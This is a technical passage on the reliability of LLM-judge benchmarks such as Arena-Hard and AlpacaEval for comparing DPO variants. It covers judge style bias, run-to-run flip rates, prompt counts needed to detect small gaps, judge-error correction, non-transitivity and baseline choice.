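In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked whether higher scores from a judge accompany progress on other measures. They first compared rankings of eight leading models. Arena-Hard correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, but only at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two large collections of questions with known answers. LiveBench and HELM correlated at 0.94 with each other. Chatbot Arena's human votes also correlated only loosely with the known-answer tests (0.65 and 0.68), so the judge alone doesn't explain the gap.

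SOS-Bench combines 19 existing tests of knowledge, instruction-following and safety, and has 152,380 questions or tasks. It was run on versions of Llama-3-8B before and after DPO on UltraFeedback.

| Training | Knowledge | Instruction-following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu data | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Tülu data, then DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| Magpie data | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
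| Magpie data, then DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| UltraChat, then DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |

The clearest example is in the first and third rows, where the Tülu model without DPO was better than the Magpie model without DPO at all three kinds of checkable task, but its Arena-Hard score was less than a quarter as high. DPO raised every model's Arena-Hard score and slightly lowered its knowledge score. The changes in instruction-following were smaller than the margin of error (about 3.5 points). The only large improvement on the checkable tests was in safety, which rose by five points in the Magpie model but by only about half a point in the other two.

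Supervised fine-tuning mattered more than preference optimisation. Across the data sets that Feuer and colleagues compared, the number of examples and the variety of prompts best predicted SOS-Bench scores. Arena-Hard was the only measure that didn't follow this pattern. However, all these models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and UltraFeedback was the only preference data.

To find out what the judge was rewarding, they had it give an overall verdict and separate verdicts on five criteria. Across four judges, the style verdicts correlated with the overall score at 0.999, correctness at 0.88, safety at 0.73 and conciseness at 0.11. These correlations are weaker evidence of a bias towards style than they appear, because the same judge gave all the verdicts together, and a judge that rates an answer highly overall may also give it good marks on every criterion, including style.

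A second experiment altered the answers themselves. It started with the Magpie model trained with DPO and measured how much of its Arena-Hard score each change cost:

| Change to every answer | Score lost |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

Few users would rather have a false answer than a sarcastic one. The comparison isn't quite even, because the sarcasm ran through the whole answer while the error affected a single fact. The judge was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and current judges are much better at finding errors. But most preference-optimisation papers of that period used judges of about that generation to train and rank their models, and those judges could easily have missed a false statement.

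### Preference as a measurement of its own

One can reply that these sets were never meant to measure correctness. Zheng and colleagues promoted them because MMLU barely distinguished LLaMA from Alpaca, and a test that agreed perfectly with MMLU would add nothing. *Olmo 3* defends AlpacaEval similarly, in a passage that seems to parody a chatbot's style. It argues that most people like answers with some flair, that lists and bold text help them skim, and that few other tests measure how well a model chats. It also admits that a small laboratory is "incentivized to maximize the benchmark—even if we don't like it", because high scores bring attention.

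The reply defends the test sets well, and even Feuer and colleagues accept that approximating an average person's preferences has some value. But the reply doesn't defend papers that use judged scores to claim better reasoning, more accurate answers or less harm. Feuer and colleagues point to several such papers, including SimPO's. Those claims need their own tests, because a preference score supports only claims about preference.

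### Whether the published order survives

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight methods with the same data and the same search for settings, covering at least six values of *β* and four learning rates for each. With Llama 3.1 8B, the Arena-Hard scores were:

| Method | Arena-Hard | Type |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | Pairwise |
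| ORPO | 20.9 | Pairwise |
| IPO | 19.1 | Pairwise |
| DPO | 19.0 | Pairwise |
| APO-Zero | 17.3 | Pointwise |
| Cal-DPO | 15.2 | Pointwise |
| NCA | 15.1 | Pointwise |
| ASFT | 13.5 | Pointwise |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 2.6 | – |

Each score has a margin of roughly two points either way, so the top four are hard to separate. SimPO leads DPO by 2.5 points here. In the SimPO paper's closest setup, which used the slightly older Llama 3, it led by 7.5 points.

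The clearest difference is between pairwise and pointwise methods. A pairwise loss depends on the gap between the two answers' scores, while a pointwise loss pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down separately, even when the model already ranks them correctly. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that this wastes capacity the model could use on harder pairs. All four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones, which would have a 1 in 70 chance of happening if the ranking were random. Gorbatovski and colleagues found the same split with Mistral 7B, but not consistently with a 3-billion-parameter model. On an easy summarisation task, seven of the eight methods had win rates between 90% and 93%.

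ORPO shows how much tuning can change a method's score. Its inventors designed it to combine supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage, with no *β*. When Gorbatovski and colleagues separated the stages, ORPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 14.8% to 24.1%, compared with 23.4% for DPO. In another setup, tuning an added *β* brought 3.5 more points. Zhao and colleagues, who used the original loss, had found ORPO 15 points behind DPO. The order is different again on tests with known answers, where *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), which largely repeated SimPO's setups, found ORPO ahead of the other variants on instruction-following, mathematics and a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

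Few of these studies repeat training with different random seeds. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO and 19 variants, five times each, and tested the results on GSM8K. DPO averaged 49.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs, so a single lucky run could produce the kind of gain that papers report. After correction for the 19 comparisons, no variant was significantly better than DPO. ORPO came closest, scoring 4.1 points higher. SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2%. But among five methods tested on a 7-billion-parameter model, SimPO came first, with 85.8% against DPO's 83.9%.

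SimPO's poor result on the small model may be due to its settings. Li lists *β* = 0.1 and, for SimPO, *γ* = 0.5. To reach that margin, the winner's average log probability per token would have to exceed the loser's by 0.5/0.1 = 5, which makes each token about 150 times as probable. With *β* = 2 and *γ* = 1, which Meng and colleagues used for one of their models, a difference of 0.5 is enough. Using the same *β* for every method therefore does not mean that they are equally well tuned. Li also discovered that a fault in a common training tool had made runs with different seeds identical, so a paper could report no variation across several seeds without having tested for it. Li suspects that the fault has affected other studies.

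Li's results come from mathematics, so they don't show which method writes the most appealing chat answers. Still, studies using quite different tests have also found that most variants have no dependable advantage over DPO. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) found the same for IPO, CPO, KTO and ORPO on writing product reviews, and went back to DPO. The training data may deserve more attention. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) kept DPO fixed, varied the preference data, and got better results from a small, carefully chosen mixture than from larger individual data sets.

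### Development tests and held-out tests

Developers of open models use tests to make hundreds of choices about data and settings. Their scores on those tests are then too optimistic, because they kept whatever did well on them. *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute's report on its Tülu 3 models, therefore divides its tests for each skill into a development set and an unseen set. The developers also released a tool for removing test questions from training data.

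The institute's later report, *Olmo 3*, includes AlpacaEval 2 among the development tests. To choose prompts for DPO, the developers trained a model on each of 11 mixtures and compared the models' scores on nine tests, along with the average. AlpacaEval 2 scores ranged from 31.2 to 45.4 across the mixtures, while MMLU scores ranged from 64.7 to 68.1. Because tests with more varied scores have more influence on a plain average, AlpacaEval 2 counted about four times as much as MMLU in this choice. Olmo 3's final AlpacaEval score is still useful for describing the model, but it is no longer an independent check on the training recipe.

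The developers did keep four safety tests unseen until the end. From supervised fine-tuning to the final 7-billion-parameter instruct model, the score on HarmBench, a development test of harmful requests, rose from 87.7 to 94.9. The score fell from 93.5 to 88.1 on StrongReject, an unseen test that disguises such requests in various ways, and from 90.0 to 75.2 on DoAnythingNow, a development test that also uses disguised requests. It is more likely that the later training made the model better at refusing plain requests and easier to trick than that it overfitted the model to the development tests, because the larger drop was on one of those tests.

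The Olmo 3 developers also adopted one part of SimPO, length normalisation. They train with DPO and divide each answer's log probability ratio by its length, but they keep the frozen copy of the starting model and use no margin. Length normalisation was the component that helped most in RainbowPO's tests.

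## How far a ranking moves when prompts, judge or baseline change

Many reported leads for new preference-optimisation methods are only two or three points. A lead that small may depend on which prompts are in the set, which judge compares the answers, how that judge votes on a particular run, and which model is the baseline. Researchers have measured all four effects, which differ considerably in size.

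### The same judge, run ten times

To make verdicts repeatable, researchers usually fix the judge's version and set its temperature to zero, so it always picks the most probable next word. *Pinned and Still Unstable* tested how well this works. Ten recent models answered the prompts of MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard once. Four judges then evaluated the same stored answers ten times, with identical input each time.

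The flip rate is the chance that two runs give different verdicts on the same comparison. If a judge picks the tested model in seven runs and the baseline in three, 7 × 3 = 21 of the 45 possible pairs of runs disagree, a flip rate of 47%. These are the averages over all comparisons:

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | – |
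| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% |

The flips are concentrated in a few comparisons. On Arena-Hard, Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 87.5% of comparisons. For the other 12.5%, a random pair of runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

Yorke found a much higher flip rate with GPT-4.1, which gave a different result on 21% of Arena-Hard prompts. Part of the difference may come from the baseline, because most of these ten models are far better than the March 2023 GPT-4 and few comparisons with it are close. The cloud service may also have returned stored verdicts instead of running the judge again, so the true flip rates could be higher and Haiku may be less consistent than it appears.

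Most of this noise averages out of the ranking. With Gemini as the judge, the top three and the top five contained the same models in every run, and only models with similar win rates changed places. Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B, with AlpacaEval win rates of 39.6% and 39.3%, swapped places in four of the ten runs. Rankings were less stable with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, and the top three on Arena-Hard differed in about half of all pairs of runs.

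A short calculation explains why the noise matters so little overall. If a judge picks the tested model with probability *p* on some prompt, two runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is twice the variance of a single verdict. A flip rate of 4.9% therefore means an average variance of about 0.025. Over 500 prompts, the re-runs contribute a standard error of

√(0.025 / 500) = 0.7 points

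to the win rate, whereas the total standard error can be as high as 2.2 points. Nearly all of the rest comes from the choice of prompts.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* reached the same conclusion by resampling. For each of the nine pairs of adjacent models in a ranking, it redrew the prompts, the judge's runs, or both, 20,000 times. It counted a pair as unresolved if the higher-ranked model stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of the draws.

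| Test and judge | Unresolved pairs, redrawing prompts | Redrawing judge runs | Redrawing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Arena-Hard, Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.5 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.6 | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Haiku 4.5 | 2 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
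| AlpacaEval 2, Sonnet 4.5 | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

A perfectly repeatable judge would have distinguished at most one more pair of models. The counts depend on how close these ten models are, so they would differ for another group.

### How many prompts a two-point gap needs

Suppose two models have win rates near 50% against the same baseline and really differ by two points. By the usual convention, a test should raise a false alarm in only 5% of cases when the models are equal, and detect a real gap in 80% of cases. These two requirements correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors. Near 50%, a single verdict has a variance of 0.25. If the two models' results are independent, the difference between them has twice that variance, and the number of prompts needed is

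*n* = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.02² = 9,800

That is about twelve times the size of AlpacaEval.

The two models' results are seldom independent, because both models answer the same prompts. Both will probably win where the baseline's answer is poor. If their results on individual prompts have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the difference is multiplied by 1 − *ρ*. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the number of prompts needed, to 4,900.

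Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses exams to explain the gain from comparing models on the same questions. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, last year's questions may have been easier. If both took the same exam, a difference in questions can't explain the ten-point gap, so the gap is stronger evidence that the second student is better.

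To get this benefit, a researcher must subtract one model's result from the other's on each prompt and calculate the standard error from those differences. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the gain "free" because it requires no new data. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that the variance of the paired difference was usually about the same as that of a single model's score, as expected if the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.5. Most of this evidence comes from tests with known answers, such as programming and mathematics, so the correlation between win rates may differ.

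The same formula gives the smallest gap that each test set can reliably detect:

| Prompts | Independent results | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 22.1 points | 15.7 points |
| 500 | 8.9 points | 6.3 points |
| 805 | 7.0 points | 4.9 points |

Most of the differences between variants of DPO are smaller than any of these.

Checking whether two models' confidence intervals overlap, as separability does, loses the benefit of pairing. If both scores have a standard error of *s*, the intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 3.9*s*. With a correlation of 0.5 between the scores, a paired test needs a gap of only 2*s*. A paired test would therefore distinguish some neighbouring models that a leaderboard shows as tied.

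Researchers can also reduce noise without writing new prompts. Wang distinguishes noise due to the choice of questions from noise due to the model, which may answer the same question well on one try and badly on the next. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical comparison of two models needs a gap of 11 points to be significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers that to 8 points, as does averaging over many answers per problem. Doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

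In the resampling results above, each model wrote only one answer per prompt, so redrawing the prompts also captured random variation in the answers. Some of the instability that seems to come from using too few prompts may therefore come from sampling too few answers per prompt.

Collecting more answers to each prompt can't fully replace adding prompts. Five answers to each of MT-Bench's 80 questions give less information than one answer to each of 400 questions. Treating repeated answers as independent makes the standard error too small, so *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, has a separate method for them.

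### A second judge

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, changing the judge moved the rankings more than rerunning the same judge did. On Arena-Hard, two runs of Gemini typically ordered about one of the 45 model pairs differently, while Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 disagreed on about eight. On AlpacaEval, the two judges disagreed on only one pair.

The study also listed 15 expected orderings, mostly because a company sells one model as better than another, or because one is newer or ranks higher on public leaderboards. Of these, 12 held in all ten runs with Gemini as judge, but only eight held in every run of every judge. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked itself above Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard, but all three Claude judges ranked Qwen higher.

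That looks like self-preference, but unfinished answers could also be the cause. A length limit had cut off about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers, and judges may differ in how harshly they mark them. This could also explain why the judges agreed much more on AlpacaEval, where the limit affected very few answers.

### Correcting a score for the judge's mistakes

A judge's systematic errors need a different remedy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adapts a correction that statisticians published in 1978 for imperfect tests, such as medical screening. The paper describes it for answers that are either correct or incorrect, but it also works for win rates without ties.

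Let *θ* be the true win rate, meaning the share of prompts on which people prefer the tested model's answer. The judge's sensitivity, *q*₁, is the probability that it picks the tested model when people do. Its specificity, *q*₀, is the probability that it picks the baseline when people do. The judge awards the tested model a win either correctly or by mistake, so the observed win rate *p* will on average be

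*p* = *q*₁*θ* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − *θ*)

Solving for *θ* gives the correction:

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

With an observed win rate of 60%, a specificity of 0.80 and a sensitivity of 0.85, this is

*θ* = (0.60 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.65 = 61.5%

The correction is small because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel here. They would cancel exactly at a true win rate of 57%. The judge overrates models below that rate and underrates models above it, so a true 30% would appear as 39.5%, and a true 80% as 72%.

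As with AlpacaFarm's coin tosses, judge error rates that are equal for every model only shrink the gaps between models, here to 65% of their true size. To notice that the judge is more lenient towards one model, a researcher would have to measure the error rates for each model separately.

Measuring them takes a calibration sample, a set of comparisons that both people and the judge have decided. This adds uncertainty of its own. If the sample contains *m*₁ comparisons that the tested model truly won and *m*₀ that it truly lost, the variance of the corrected win rate is approximately

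[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*² *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁ ] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

The first term comes from the *n* test prompts and the other two from the calibration sample. In the example with 805 prompts, the uncorrected 60% has a 95% margin of 3.4 points either way. Dividing by 0.65 widens the margin to 5.2 points, even if the error rates are known exactly. If the error rates are estimated from 100 true wins and 100 true losses, the margin grows to 9.6 points.

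At that size, the correction isn't worthwhile for a single model. Human ratings alone, on a random 200 of the comparisons, would give a margin of only 6.7 points. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method beats human ratings alone only for some combinations of judge accuracy and true score. The method makes more sense when one calibration sample can be used for many models, but then the judge has to make mistakes at similar rates for all of them.

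Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the true score and the judge's error rates together to make better use of a small sample. They restrict the error rates to a range that the human labels make plausible, which can introduce a little bias but prevents a few unlucky labels from producing an absurd correction. Their basic method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. A version that treats the judge's confident and unconfident verdicts separately reduced it by up to about 30%, and the gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

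### Two votes or ninety-two

To find the two votes that decided first place on Chatbot Arena, Huang and colleagues estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the votes that contributed most, and calculated the ranking again. They applied the method to several sets of comparisons, including MT-Bench:

| Comparisons | Decided by | Removals that change first place | Share |
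|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| MT-Bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

They suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because experts rated the answers and its questions were carefully designed. Their own table makes the first reason doubtful. When a language model replaced the experts, the share fell only from 2.7% to 1.7%, which is still about 90 times the share for Chatbot Arena when a language model judged it.

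The choice of models is a simpler explanation for the robustness of MT-Bench's ranking than its questions, though the questions may have helped. The MT-Bench votes cover only six models, ranging from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4. The top two, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, had MT-Bench scores more than a point apart, whereas the top two on Chatbot Arena were nearly level. Huang and colleagues also found that models with close scores swap places more easily. Testing whether MT-Bench's questions make a ranking more robust would require ranking the same models with both sets of prompts.

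Rankings can be this fragile even without noisy raters. In a record of 109,892 NBA games, where nobody disputes who won, removing 17 games changed the top team.

### Judges that prefer A to B, B to C and C to A

Comparing every model with one baseline assumes that a judge that prefers A to B and B to C will also prefer A to C. Xu, Ruis and colleagues tested this on AlpacaEval's instructions in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). As the judge, GPT-4 Turbo violated this assumption on 4.0% of prompts for three models of clearly different strength and on 8.5% for three similar ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo violated it on 21% to 23% of prompts, whichever models it compared.

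Position bias caused many of these cases, but some occurred on prompts where GPT-4 Turbo's preferences did not change with the order of the answers. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but produced more inconsistent preferences. Allowing ties made both problems worse.

When Xu and colleagues averaged over all the prompts and both orders, no three models beat one another in a circle, but the win rates were still inconsistent. GPT-4 Turbo drew with GPT-4o, so the two should have beaten Claude 3 Opus equally often. GPT-4o beat it 68% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 72%.

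Changing the baseline can reorder close models. Xu and colleagues used each of 20 models in turn as the baseline, which gave 20 rankings. Only four models kept the same place in all 20, and any two rankings agreed on 61% of places on average. These figures exaggerate the changes, because one swap of neighbours changes two places. Some close models would also swap by chance even with a perfectly consistent judge, because 805 prompts are too few to separate them.

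The alternative is a round robin, in which the judge compares every model with every other and a Bradley–Terry model turns the results into scores. With length control, this raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%. About 13 of the 190 pairs of models were ranked in a different order from the Arena's, down from 17. This is a modest improvement, given that a round robin requires 190 model comparisons instead of 19.

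A version with fewer matches works like a binary search. It compares a new model with one from the middle of the ranking, then with stronger or weaker opponents depending on the result. Adding a model to a list of 20 takes five matches, and the final ranking agrees with Chatbot Arena almost as well as the round robin's does.

### Why the best model makes a poor baseline

Most leaderboards will probably keep a single baseline because it is simple and cheap, so it matters which model they choose. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 baselines on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard's second version. They compared each resulting ranking with a full round robin by the same judge and with Chatbot Arena. These are some of the Kendall correlations with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge:

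| Baseline | Correlation with round robin | Correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.514 |
| o3-mini | 0.948 | 0.486 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 0.581 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 0.448 |
| o3 | 0.818 | 0.324 |

OpenAI's o3 was the strongest of the 22 models and the worst baseline. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those verdicts don't show how the others compare. A very weak baseline, such as AlpacaEval's first one, has the opposite problem of losing to the other models too often. Baselines from the middle of the ranking worked best. Arena-Hard's official baseline for hard prompts, o3-mini, is a good one.

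Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the choice of baseline affects the ranking about as much as the choice of judge. But even with the best baseline in the table, the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena is only 0.58, and the average over all 22 baselines is 0.48. A better baseline mainly brings the ranking closer to the one the judge would produce in a round robin, which may still differ from what people prefer.

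They also calculated how many prompts a comparison needs. Their test uses only informative prompts, those on which the two models get different verdicts against the baseline. If one model does better on 55% of these, a one-sided test needs 617 of them. Only 45% of prompts are informative with o3 as the baseline, so the set would need 1,372 prompts. With o3-mini, 61% are informative, so the set would need about 1,010. Both numbers are higher than the 750 prompts available.

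Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing two or three models directly. Most papers that propose a variant of DPO could do this, since their main claim compares one new method with one old one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, win rates of 51% and 49% against a shared baseline imply that the first model beats the second 52% of the time. Detecting this preference in a direct comparison takes about 4,900 prompts, as many as the paired test needs at a correlation of 0.5, and the result doesn't depend on a third model.

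### Keeping only the informative prompts

Dropping hundreds of prompts that add nothing to a ranking would save money. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, describe how to do this with the subjects in MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. In results from 15 models, the virology questions hardly separated any of them, while the clinical knowledge questions divided them into several groups. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest using one part of the data to find the informative subjects and the rest to rank the models. Using the same questions for both would favour those on which one model got lucky.

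A shorter set also covers fewer kinds of request, which can change the result. Neuhof and Benjamini could clearly distinguish the 15 models when they treated every answer as a separate observation. But when they treated the 57 subjects as a sample of all the subjects one might ask about, the models' possible ranks overlapped, and three models could each have been fourth. Prompt wording mattered much less than the subject.

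Chatbot Arena's votes also depend on the kind of prompt. In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) analysed about 55,000 votes and found that the estimated order of five models changed with prompt length. For long prompts, the order of several models remained uncertain. A selection of mostly short prompts could therefore produce a different ranking with less uncertainty.

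A prompt that separates models may still put them in the wrong order, as the random WildChat prompts in the Arena-Hard experiment showed. If researchers kept the prompts with the largest differences in verdicts, they might mostly keep those on which the judge reacts strongly to length or formatting. BenchBuilder avoids this particular problem because it selects prompts by their content, regardless of which models win.
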